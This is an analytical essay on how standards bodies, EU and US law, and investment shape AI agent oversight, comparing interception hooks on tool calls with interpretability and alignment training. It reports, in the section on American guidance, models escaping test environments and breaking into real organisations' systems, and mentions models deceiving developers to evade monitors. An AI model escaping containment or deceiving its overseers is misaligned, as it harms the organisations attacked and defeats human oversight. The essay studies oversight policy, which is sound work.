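Herman Errico wrote AARM alone and published it in February 2026. Vanta, which sells software for proving compliance with security standards, then donated it to the CSAI Foundation, part of an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance. The foundation adopted it on 29 April. One of AARM's new co-leads recounts this history in the newsletter Resilient Cyber and argues that enforcement outside the agent's reasoning is "the only reliable alternative" to instructions that a model may ignore. Bargury has similarly dismissed "soft guardrails" and "wishful system prompts". These people may well have chosen to work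 on interception because they already believed in it, so their commercial interests only partly explain what they write.

The Agent Control Specification (Microsoft) is still the most closely tied to one company. The code is in Microsoft's repository, and Microsoft's announcement credits nine employees. But CrewAI, which makes a popular framework for building agents, has endorsed the specification, and Microsoft invites outsiders to report problems, suggest changes and write adapters for other frameworks.

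Microsoft has said it wants to give up some of this control. Its *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), which announced the larger package in April, says that governance of agents is "too important to be controlled by any single vendor". It says Microsoft hopes to move the toolkit to a foundation, and mentions talks with OWASP's community and others. It also recommends Microsoft's Azure cloud as the fastest way to put the toolkit into production. These aims are compatible, since a company can give away a specification and earn money from the computers that run it.

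Agent Lightning, one of the toolkit's original seven packages, enforces policies while an agent is trained by reinforcement learning and adjusts the agent's rewards accordingly. The same company applies policies during training as well as at run time, though its hook specification has no field for recording how that training went.

The other two designs in the earlier comparison, AARTS and the Agent Policy Specification, have attracted less institutional support.

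### Governments and formal standards bodies

The US government has mostly left the drafting to industry. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then known as CAISI and now as CAISSI. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three strands of work:

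1. Helping industry to develop standards for agents, and promoting American leadership in international standards bodies.
2. Encouraging open-source communities to develop and maintain protocols.
3. Funding or carrying out research on the security and identity of agents.

NIST asked for comments on agent security and on how agents should identify themselves, and planned meetings about barriers to adoption in particular industries. Interpretability could fit under security research, but NIST's announcement doesn't mention it. NIST joined the Agentic AI Foundation as a non-voting associate member in the quarter to October.

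The IETF, which maintains TCP and OAuth, has no company members, and its working groups look for rough consensus instead of counting votes. Anyone can submit a draft. Vandoulas (2026), in *Agent Interaction & Delegation Protocol (AIDP)*, proposes that agents should act only through a component called the Execution Boundary. An agent sends it a structured request, and the component checks the agent's identity, its permissions and whether anyone has revoked them. If any check fails, the component rejects the request. Otherwise it carries out the action and returns a record that the agent can match to its request.

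This is another form of interception, although it checks whether the agent has permission to act, and a harmful action can pass that check. Vandoulas treats the agent's software as untrusted and leaves the model's design out of scope. The draft had no formal standing and was due to expire on 15 July 2026. Like Hardt's AAuth proposal, it shows that submitting an idea to the IETF is easy, but a published standard usually needs a working group willing to spend years on it.

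In Europe, the committee writing standards for the AI Act is JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. Its work may matter more than any of the hook specifications, because a company that follows an approved European standard can be legally presumed to comply with the act. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, vote on the standards, and larger countries' votes carry more weight. These bodies also nominate the experts who draft the standards, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time.

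Standards work favours organisations that can spare staff for years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that companies and consultancies employed just over half of the committee's members. European consumer and worker groups can comment on drafts, and receive some public money to do so, but they can't vote.

### Do the writers' interests explain what they left out?

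Security vendors sell policy engines and related services, and a shared hook makes both cheaper to sell. A field for probe scores would be of little use to a vendor whose customers have no probes.

Companies that use agents want controls they can move from one product to another. Bloomberg's interest in checking citations and adding company data to questions suggests that these companies also care about the quality of answers. They might welcome a reliable warning from inside a model.

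Only developers can supply such warnings for closed models, and they have reasons to be cautious. Detailed internal data could help a competitor copy a model, or help an attacker find inputs that a probe misses. A published score could also become evidence against the developer after an accident. These worries are weaker for a single number than for raw activations, so a developer might be willing to report that a probe had flagged a request without sharing the underlying data.

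The four sets of authors have different interests, yet all of them left out internal evidence. Zenity sells agent security, Bloomberg and Saxo Bank use agents in their businesses, Microsoft sells cloud computing and trains its own models, and Vandoulas submitted a draft as an individual. The omission therefore doesn't seem to come from security vendors writing the standards. The most likely common cause is that all four wanted their standards to work with any model.

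This makes the developers' behaviour more informative than the vendors'. Anthropic and OpenAI have seats on the foundation's board and technical committee, and their employees help to maintain MCP. Both companies also have researchers who study models' internal states, so they are well placed to propose a standard way to report a probe's result. None of the foundation's projects or working groups has taken this on. The companies may see little demand for it, think the methods aren't ready, or prefer to act on the results themselves. These explanations have very different implications for the lock-in claim, and the foundation's records don't show which of them apply.

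### Who is missing

People who work on interpretability and alignment are hard to find in these groups. The Agentic AI Foundation's Governing Board listed eight members in July 2026, whose jobs included developer relations, open-source programmes, AI platforms and intellectual property law. None had a listed role in interpretability or alignment, though several worked for companies with large teams in those fields. This makes sense for a board that supervises software projects, but a researcher who wanted a field for internal evidence would have to explain the idea to people from other specialities.

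The people an agent might harm, such as customers whose data it leaks, are also missing. The company that deploys the agent decides what to check for. TechIntelPro lists Consumer Reports, which tests products for buyers, among the associates that joined the foundation in May, alongside universities, national laboratories and the US Army. Associates can take part in discussions but can't vote.

The cheapest silver membership costs $5,000, and contributing to a project such as Agent Skills is free. A small company may be able to afford the fee but not an engineer who attends a meeting every two weeks and writes sample code in between. The interceptor group expects working code in at least two programming languages before it counts its project a success, and employers with large engineering teams can provide that more easily.

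### Open licences and rival specifications

Supporters of these standards have a good reply to the charge that a few companies control them. Microsoft and Zenity released their specifications under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell them. Hundreds of organisations have joined the Agentic AI Foundation. A deployer who dislikes one hook design can choose from several others.

The licence protects against Microsoft neglecting its specification or turning it to its own advantage, because another group could publish a modified version the next day. But that version would be useful only if the makers of agents built it into their products. The licence also doesn't transfer the name, logo, website address or repository, all of which Anthropic handed over when it donated Agent Skills. Whoever holds these can decide which version most people treat as official.

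Many people join the discussions, but few take part in formal decisions. A company can pay $200,000 for a gold membership and still share one board seat with every other gold member, with no seat on the technical committee. But voting rights may matter less than who does the work. At the outset, four people led the interceptor group, two coordinated the Agent Control Standard and one wrote AARM. Any of these efforts could have turned out quite different if a couple of interpretability researchers had joined at the start.

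The specifications do compete with one another, which should stop any one vendor from charging too much or refusing to fix a bad format. This competition does little to help internal approaches to oversight, because all the competing specifications are designed for interception.

Resilient Cyber points out that the makers of Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and several other coding agents added hooks to their products without coordinating. The standards groups did not invent interception. With different members, the groups might have produced a better message format, but interception would probably have spread anyway.

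The rules also allow anyone to propose work on evidence from inside models. A university, for example, could join the Agentic AI Foundation free of charge and propose a working group on the subject. It could also submit a standard field for probe scores to the MCP interceptor group. The field would need support from that group and approval from the core maintainers, some of whom work for the companies that could supply the scores. Even if the field were approved, a developer would still have to run the probe and agree to share the result, and none of these bodies can force a developer to do either.

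## How law and official guidance could make interception compulsory

Governments can make hook standards compulsory, but the groups that write them cannot. The law more often sets a broad duty than names a specification. A standard then describes one way to meet that duty, and companies follow it because any other way is harder to defend.

### From a general duty to a buyer's checklist

The European Union's AI Act can turn a voluntary standard into something close to an obligation:

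1. The act sets a duty in general terms. For example, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use.
2. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard that spells out the duty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the request specifies which legal requirements the standard should cover.
3. A committee drafts the standard, and national standards bodies vote on it.
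4. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An annex shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements.
5. From then on, authorities presume that a system built to this "harmonised standard" complies with the requirements it covers.

The standard is still voluntary, but a company that ignores it has to show some other way that it complies with the law, and risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover if it fails. The maker of a system that identifies people by their faces at a distance may assess its own product if it has applied the harmonised standards in full, but otherwise must pay an outside body to do so.

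Customers can also extend a standard's reach. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a June 2025 Oxford paper by Roberts and Ziosi based on 50 interviews with standards experts, describes industries in which a few large buyers demand certification and so change how their suppliers work. Roberts and Ziosi expect this effect to be weaker in AI because customers are spread across many sectors. An insurer could make a similar demand before covering damage an agent might do.

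The paper also distinguishes standards that let products work together, which companies adopt with little encouragement, from standards that protect other people, which companies usually adopt only under pressure from regulators or customers. A hook standard does some of both. Vendors have their own reasons to support a common message format, but a deployer has less reason to write strict policies for it, so a legal duty would make the most difference to those policies.

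Interception would gain legal force this way only if the European committee wrote it into a harmonised standard, for example by requiring outside software to check every tool call.

### What the AI Act requires of a hiring agent

Most agents fall outside the act's strictest duties. The assistant that emailed a sales report would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and emails rejections would, because the act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses.

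Three articles matter most here. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can trace what happened and spot risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

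Article 14 goes into some detail about what the overseers must be able to do. In the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must be able to interpret the system's output, decide to disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. An interception hook could help with some of these duties more than others:

| Duty | What a hook could contribute | What it would leave undone |
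|---|---|---|
| Record events (Article 12) | A record of each tool call and verdict | Prompts and arguments, unless someone changes Microsoft's default settings |
| Interpret the output (Article 14) | The rejection email and the ranking behind it | The model's reasons for ranking a candidate low |
| Override a decision (Article 14) | An "escalate" verdict that holds the email for a person | A reviewer with enough time and knowledge to disagree |
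| Stop the system (Article 14) | A policy that denies every action | A safe way to handle half-finished work |
| Monitor use (Article 26) | Alerts and logs | Staff with the authority to act on them |

None of these duties requires software to check each action before it takes effect. Article 14 is about oversight by people, and a policy engine that automatically blocks an email involves no person. A company could instead have a recruiter approve each batch of rejections, with no hook in the agent's loop.

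Recital 73, part of the explanatory text before the act's articles, comes closest to requiring interception. In the version on Mishcon de Reya's site, it calls for systems to have, where appropriate, "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". A policy engine fits that description well, but safety training doesn't, because it changes what a model tends to do without making any action impossible. But recitals only guide the interpretation of the articles and create no duties of their own.

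By contrast, Article 9, on risk management, requires companies to first remove or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, and then to add controls for whatever remains. On that reading, a company that could prevent unfair rankings by training the model better should not rely on a policy engine to catch them.

Who has to comply may matter more than the act's wording. The act puts most duties on the "provider", the company that sells the system under its own name. The provider of a hiring agent may well have built it on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. In that case, it can add hooks but cannot read the model's activations or change its training, so interception would be the obvious way to satisfy an auditor.

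Article 25 gives the provider some leverage, because suppliers of components must agree in writing to give it the information and technical access it needs to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. A provider could try to use the clause to obtain a probe's scores from a developer, although the developer might reply that the provider can comply without them.

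### Standards that missed their deadlines

The Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They published one standard that month, on quality management for AI providers, while the others were still in development.

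The logging and oversight standards are among those still unfinished, so it remains open whether they will require interception. In its 2023 request, the Commission asked for measures that let users understand, monitor, interpret, assess and influence what a system does. A committee could satisfy that by requiring a dashboard and a stop button, or it could also require a check before every consequential action. Any draft requirement could change before the final vote.

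The delay led the EU to postpone the duties themselves. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they apply from these dates instead:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market get further relief. A provider that sells the first unit of a hiring system before December 2027 can keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) The exemption could discourage companies from adding hooks or moving to a model with better internal safeguards. This effect may be short-lived for agents, because their makers often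 replace the underlying models.

If no suitable harmonised standard exists or is likely to appear within a reasonable time, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, following these specifications earns the same presumption of compliance as following a harmonised standard. This route is faster and would let officials decide which methods to specify and whether interception is among them.

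Raposo (2026), who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and concludes that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. That time is somewhat useful for oversight methods, because the committee will now finish its work after another year or more of research on probes and training, and companies have longer to test both kinds of oversight before an auditor asks for either.

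### When companies write the rules themselves

Companies have to prepare for the act even without the standards. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that their own documents then take the standards' place. A provider certifies that its system has adequate oversight and records internally what it took "adequate" to mean. When the system harms someone, courts and regulators turn to those records because no other specification exists. The first cases then give the company's choices some of the authority of law.

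In the hiring example, the provider might write that a policy engine checks every rejection and passes the doubtful ones to a recruiter. If a regulator accepts this, other companies have good reason to copy it. Since most providers cannot work on the model itself, the early documents would probably describe interception. OWASP's Agent Control Standard could speed this up, because its backers already present it as a way to meet the act's oversight requirements.

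The essay's examples support parts of this argument. With the help of an algorithm, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefits fraud, and there was no published standard for error rates or human review to force an earlier correction. The case shows the danger of having no standard, but it doesn't show one company's method becoming the rule.

American employment law is a better precedent for lock-in. The Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified racial or sexual disparities, but doesn't define a disparity. Federal agencies supplied a definition in 1978, in guidelines written for paper-and-pencil tests. Under their best-known rule of thumb, a test is suspect if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Employers with AI hiring tools still work within those guidelines, although the guidelines fit such tools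 badly. Neither Congress nor the agencies have produced an equivalent for machine learning. So a technical choice written into official guidance can long outlast the technology it was made for, even if the guidance isn't law.

Just Security acknowledges that a company's definition may not survive court review. It proposes that lawyers and engineers draft rules together, because when one group writes first and the other only comments, the first group's vocabulary tends to stick. It also proposes testing any rule by whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. "Effective oversight" currently fails that test. A requirement to install a policy engine would pass easily, which is one reason a regulator might find interception attractive. An inspector can verify that a hook exists far more easily than they can verify that a model's training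 has worked.

### Rules for the companies that train models

The AI Act has separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test their models and reduce any "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with building weapons or a loss of human control. The Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for these duties. It points developers to a code of practice that independent experts completed in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, but Meta declined.

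Unlike the high-risk articles, the code names internal methods. Its examples of safety measures include cleaning the training data and fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests, alongside filters on inputs and outputs. It also lists ways to make a model's chain of thought more transparent as an emerging measure. For testing, it allows the use of "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a harmful trait so that they can study it.

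A signatory can therefore count safety training towards its obligations, but no clause requires it to read a model's activations. The code also carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. Developers may rely on it to show compliance, but the July 2026 amendment confirms that doing so gives them no presumption of conformity. A developer that prefers other methods can present them to the Commission instead.

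California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prescribes even less. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The law doesn't require interception, interpretability or any particular kind of training. A developer could build its framework around probes if it could defend that choice in public.

Two details of SB 53 could still affect the balance between interception and interpretability. A developer must explain in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If the industry comes to regard hooks as best practice, a developer without them will have to justify their absence. The law also requires developers to report certain incidents in which a model deceives them to escape their controls or monitoring. Logs can show that a model evaded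 a monitor, but whether it did so by deception or by accident depends partly on what was happening inside the model, which interpretability could help to establish.

EU law recognises training as a safeguard most clearly in its new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Recital 12 of the amendment gives examples of safeguards, including data cleaning and refusal training as well as runtime guardrails and content filters. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The ban addresses only a narrow class of harms, but it shows that lawmakers can require a result and let companies combine methods to achieve it.

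### American guidance after the test escapes

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations' systems. Three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, responded in October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers.

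Much of the advice on preparation concerns interception or something close to it. Under this advice, organisations should give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections to an approved list, and send permitted traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also write a policy for responding to particular situations, build tools to enforce it automatically, and be able to block or shut down an agent quickly. The remaining practices cover monitoring, evidence, recovery and reporting. None of the ten headings concerns training a model to behave better or reading its internal states.

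That is less dismissive of internal approaches than it may seem, because the document is about managing incidents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's restrictions. If a prompt injection causes the actions, the agencies do not treat the result as primarily a control incident. Their concern is the model's own behaviour, and so the failures that alignment training is meant to prevent, even though they recommend containing those failures from outside.

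*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies also want independent auditors to assess these controls, and that they warn companies against relying solely on other AI systems to restrain the ones under test. But Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI monitors, because there is too much data for people to read. A fixed rule in a policy engine would address the agencies' concern more easily than another language model would.

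The practices are voluntary, but they could become harder to avoid. The agencies link many of them to items in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which companies and auditors already use, so an auditor could add them to an existing checklist. A court might treat them as evidence of reasonable care. In California, a developer may need to discuss them in the framework SB 53 requires.

At least one developer is asking for binding rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers, deployers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control. It calls for stronger alignment as well as better monitoring and incident response. A company that trains models has an interest in rules that credit alignment as well as monitoring, and it has far more capacity to comply than a small deployer.

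American guidance is still changing. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists updated incident-response guidelines as future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the government's current term for AI.) NIST also intends to clarify how responsibility is divided among developers, deployers and users. If it gave developers a duty to share what they detect inside a model, deployers would be more likely to get that evidence. If it told each party only to secure its own systems, deployers would mostly buy more interception.

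### How firmly the law could fix a method

The legal texts do much less to entrench interception than the lock-in claim requires. The AI Act sets goals and mostly leaves the methods open, and a harmonised standard offers only one accepted way of meeting those goals. Even common specifications allow alternatives. The Council of the EU's *Standards, Conformity Assessment, Certificates, Registration* (2021), a set of slides on the original proposal, notes that companies could use equivalent solutions if they justified them, and the final act kept that option.

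Departing from the standard costs money, though. A company that replaced its hooks with probes would have to show that the probes worked at least as well, perhaps to an assessor who had never evaluated one. Google or Anthropic could afford to do this. A small company selling a hiring agent would almost certainly follow the standard, so a law that doesn't require a particular method could still steer most of the market towards one.

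The act and the standards can also change. Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate the act periodically and to propose amendments where needed, taking new technology into account. CEN and CENELEC normally review each standard within five years. The Digital Omnibus amended the act two years after the act was published, before most of the high-risk duties applied. But it mainly gave companies more time, which few of them would oppose. Removing a duty after thousands of companies had paid to comply with it would be harder, because some of them and their vendors would want to keep it.

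Roberts and Ziosi propose a way to stop formal standards from freezing a young technology. They found that established standards bodies have good reputations and careful procedures but struggle with fast technical change. They therefore want those bodies to handle "trailing-edge" issues, where knowledge is well established, and to partner with newer, more agile institutions on "leading-edge" technical work.

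Applied to agents, this would put logging, permissions and stop buttons in the formal standards and leave activation probes to the agile institutions. It would keep regulators from requiring a probe that turned out to be unreliable, but it could also make lock-in worse. If only a formal standard brings a presumption of compliance, and formal standards contain only settled methods, then companies get that presumption for using interception, while probes stay in documents that don't help them with their auditors. The partnership would prevent this. A formal standard could require companies to detect certain kinds of misbehaviour and refer to a list of accepted methods, which a more flexible body would update as the evidence changed.

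Such a list would need a fair way to compare the methods. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommended after workshops in 2022 that NIST support testbeds to monitor whether AI standards are effective. A testbed for agents could run the same harmful tasks against a policy engine, a probe and a better-trained model, alone and together, and measure how much harm got through. Regulators could then write the duty as a maximum failure rate. Without such measurements, they are more likely to require something an inspector can easily see, such as an interception hook.

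## Whether spending on interception displaces internal work

Laws and standards could steer companies towards interception without reducing internal work. A company that sells a hiring agent can install hooks to satisfy its auditor while the developer that supplies the model keeps training and studying it as before. Spending on interception can displace spending on internal work only if something connects the two.

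In the earlier worked example, internal work could shrink because the budget is fixed or because of a negative cross effect, where more interception makes additional internal work less worthwhile. A shortage of researchers who could do either kind of work would act like a fixed budget. The lock-in claim also requires the new standards to have caused the growth in interception. If companies would have bought the same interception products anyway, internal work might still shrink, but not because of the standards.

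### Who pays

Four groups pay for oversight, and they mostly buy different things:

| Payer | Spending on interception | Spending on internal work | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers | Policy engines, and staff to write policies and review alerts | Very little, unless they run models with public weights | Some vendors' growth rates |
| Developers | Monitors for their own models | Safety training, interpretability, audits | Almost no budgets |
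| Venture investors | Agent-security companies | Interpretability companies | Most large rounds |
| Grant-makers | Research on containing models that might misbehave | Research on interpretability and alignment | Programme totals |

Deployers are the main customers for policy engines. Townsend (2026), in *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, describes heads of corporate security adding guardrails to keep agents with too many permissions from causing harm. A security department that did not buy guardrails would probably spend the money on another security product. A deployer that rents a closed model can pay for better training only by switching to another developer.

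If spending on agent security is displacing anything, it may be investment in other kinds of security startup rather than internal work. Zorz (2026), in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*, reports figures from the investment firm DataTribe on young American companies. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of cybersecurity seed deals fell slightly for the second quarter in a row. AI security accounted for more than a third of those deals, and most of the companies involved were working on agents. DataTribe allows that the fall could be ordinary variation.

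### Money for agent security

Zenity (2026) announced in August that it had raised $125 million in a round led by the venture firm Norwest. Zenity's product allows, modifies or blocks an agent's action before it happens, so the round funds interception in the strict sense. The company has more than 230 employees and says its revenue tripled in each of the past two years.

Several smaller companies also raised money in 2026:

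- Straiker, which finds, tests and protects the agents inside a business, raised $64 million in June, according to Dina (2026), in *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents*.
- AIR Security raised $50 million for a firewall that checks agents' skills, plug-ins and MCP servers for malicious instructions and excessive permissions. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*, reported this in September.
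- Rein Security raised $25 million in October, as Wheatley (2026), in *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*, reported.
- Dante Security raised $10 million in November. Orbach (2026), in *Former Imperva executives raise $10 million Seed to secure AI agents*, describes a platform that connects each agent's activity to the employee responsible for it.

With Zenity's, these rounds total $274 million. The whole market must have raised more, since the list covers only five companies, but some of the money pays for inventories and records as well as for blocking actions.

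Acquisitions were larger. In July 2026 Cyera announced a $1 billion deal for Oasis Security, and two days later Okta announced it would buy Permiso. Zorz counts both as purchases of agent security, although the targets are identity companies, whose products deal with who or what may log in to a system. Bigger security firms had started buying AI guardrail companies the year before. In September 2025 F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, and CrowdStrike about $260 million for Pangea.

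### Money for internal work

The best-funded independent interpretability company is probably Goodfire, in San Francisco. It raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors that it says include Anthropic. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Some of this money will pay for work that has little to do with oversight, such as scientific discovery. Goodfire has already found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by using interpretability to study a model trained on biological data.

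OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The article reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its models had caused security breaches. That price would have been at least four times Goodfire's February valuation, and five times what Cyera agreed to pay for Oasis.

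Developers' own teams do much of the interpretability work and nearly all of the safety training of leading models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish budgets for either. The closest public figure is for monitoring. In August, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported on safeguards that OpenAI was introducing after it paused some training of its most advanced models. The 20% is a rate, so it does not show the total cost, and there is no matching rate for alignment research.

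Grants are smaller but easier to trace. In early 2025 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for about $40 million of technical research on AI safety. The UK's AI Security Institute started its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, which grew to £27 million by February 2026 after OpenAI and Microsoft joined. Governments and charities therefore matter a great deal to university researchers, but one Goodfire funding round raised more than both programmes combined.

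### Which figures can be compared

The closest comparison is between Zenity, an agent security company that raised $125 million, and Goodfire, an interpretability company that raised $150 million. Both raised the money from venture investors in 2026 and can spend it over several years on staff and products. Goodfire raised slightly more, but a fuller list of companies would almost certainly put agent security ahead, because it has many more startups than interpretability.

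An acquisition price is a poor measure of how much work gets funded. Most of the $1 billion for Oasis goes to the people who already own it, and the deal doesn't require anyone to hire another engineer. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire is evidence of how much a developer thought interpretability might be worth, but it did not add $5 billion to spending on the field.

Shares of funding can also be misleading. Goodfire's 2026 round is about 35% of the combined total for Goodfire and the five agent-security companies. Suppose that next year the agent-security companies raised twice as much and Goodfire raised $200 million. Interpretability's share would fall to 27%, even though it had a third more money than before. Showing displacement requires an estimate of what internal work would have received without the spending on interception, and a falling share doesn't provide one.

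### Where the money and people overlap

Venture investors could in principle move money between interception and internal work. None of the investors that Zenity names appears in Goodfire's announcement, but Lightspeed has backed both Goodfire and Straiker. A firm that funds both hasn't had to choose between them, and money was not especially scarce in 2026. By DataTribe's figures, American companies raised $187.25 billion in seed to Series E rounds in the first three quarters, nearly double the figure for the same period of 2025.

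Grant programmes come closer to having a fixed budget. Both of the programmes above covered methods for containing models as well as interpretability, so a reviewer who chose a proposal on one topic could have to reject a proposal on the other. However, both programmes began before either hook standard existed, and their funders chose the mix of topics for reasons unrelated to the standards.

Interception and internal work most clearly draw on the same resources at AI developers, where monitors, safety training and interpretability experiments can all use the same computers. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing each job needs, a full cluster can run only about 83% as many jobs, and some of the lost jobs could be alignment experiments. OpenAI could protect those experiments by buying more computers or cutting other work, but the 20% figure alone doesn't show what it did.

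Developers also compete for people. Goodfire says its team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Sam Altman was particularly interested in one of them, Nick Cammarata, who used to work at OpenAI, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. These researchers changed employers but stayed in internal work. Zenity employs people who find ways to hijack agents, for example with a malicious calendar invitation, and someone good at that could not easily switch to studying activations.

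The researchers interception might draw away from internal work are those at AI developers who know how to train and test language models. They could build a monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought or work on a probe. Both projects need similar skills, and there may not be enough people for both. But a deployer's decision to install a standard policy engine would affect this choice only indirectly, because the developer employs these researchers and decides what they work on.

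OpenAI's acquisition plans may also bear on this question. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reports that OpenAI had begun discussing a purchase of Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes security flaws in open-source code. OpenAI has therefore considered buying both an interpretability company and a security company, but nothing in the reports suggests that it saw them as alternatives.

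### Why deployers would buy interception anyway

The main rival to the lock-in explanation is that deployers need interception for reasons unrelated to standards. Most of them cannot see inside the models they use. Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, reports that security executives believe businesses can no longer assume a provider's built-in safeguards will meet their needs. Many of these executives sell alternatives to those safeguards, but a deployer that can't inspect a model's safeguards has good reason to add some of its own.

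Deployers also need records. The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, an opinion piece, points out that even perfect alignment would not give an auditor a record of who used the model, on what data and under whose policy. If the sales assistant never sent anything to the wrong person, its owner would still want to know which employee had asked for the customer table on Tuesday, and better training wouldn't supply that. Some spending on interception would therefore continue even if internal methods succeeded completely, and for that part the cross effect is close to zero.

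A log does not settle every question of responsibility, though. Montenegro (2026) argues in *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* that people authorise an agent's goal and the agent then works out the actions. In the version of the sales task that went wrong, the user asked for a report to go to the leadership team but never approved an email to an outside partner. A policy engine could record that the agent proposed the email during her session and used her credentials, but that record would not show that she had approved it. Deployers may need people to authorise tasks more precisely at the start, and hooks can't do that for them.

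The timing also supports the rival explanation. OWASP's Agent Control Standard appeared in late May 2026, and Microsoft's Agent Control Specification followed six days later. By then, Zenity's revenue had been tripling for two years and large security companies had bought several makers of AI guardrails. Montenegro noted in June that no regulatory deadline was forcing companies to act.

Funding might have helped produce the standards. Zenity, where the OWASP standard began, says its new investment will help define the security standards that businesses rely on. A company with growing sales can afford to pay people to write specifications. If funding did help produce the standards, the fact that both rose together would be weak evidence that the standards attracted the money.

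### Coding agents already had similar hooks

The makers of coding agents built hooks into their products without waiting for a standards body. *The Agent Hook Convergence* compares five of them:

| Coding agent | Maker | Hook before a tool runs |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | `PreToolUse` |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | `PreToolUse` |
| Gemini CLI | Google | `BeforeTool` |
| Kiro | Amazon Web Services | `PreToolUse` |
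| OpenCode | SST | `tool.execute.before` |

All five also have a hook after a tool runs. In the first four, the agent's software starts a small program, sends it a description of the proposed action as structured text, and waits. The program can allow or block the action, usually by returning a number when it finishes (0 to allow, 2 to block). OpenCode does much the same through plug-ins.

The formats differ only slightly. For example, the field that holds the details of a tool call is `tool_input` in Codex and `toolInput` in Gemini CLI. *The Agent Hook Convergence* estimates that fewer than twenty lines of code could translate between the four command-line formats. In June 2026 the security company Endor Labs released a product that applies one set of policies across several coding agents through these hooks.

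*The Agent Hook Convergence* argues that engineers facing the same problem arrived at the same design because there are few workable ways to supervise an agent's loop. That is probably part of the explanation, but three of the products use exactly the same name, `PreToolUse`, which looks more like copying than coincidence. Anthropic had added hooks to Claude Code in mid-2025, and other makers could read its documentation.

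Copying would still count against the claim that formal standards caused interception to spread, since Anthropic's hooks came about a year before them. It would fit a broader lock-in claim better, because a popular product can set a pattern that others then find hard to leave. Farrell and Simcoe list following a leader as one route to compatibility. Anyone who blames standards for displacement would then have to include informal standards and look for displacement from 2025 onward.

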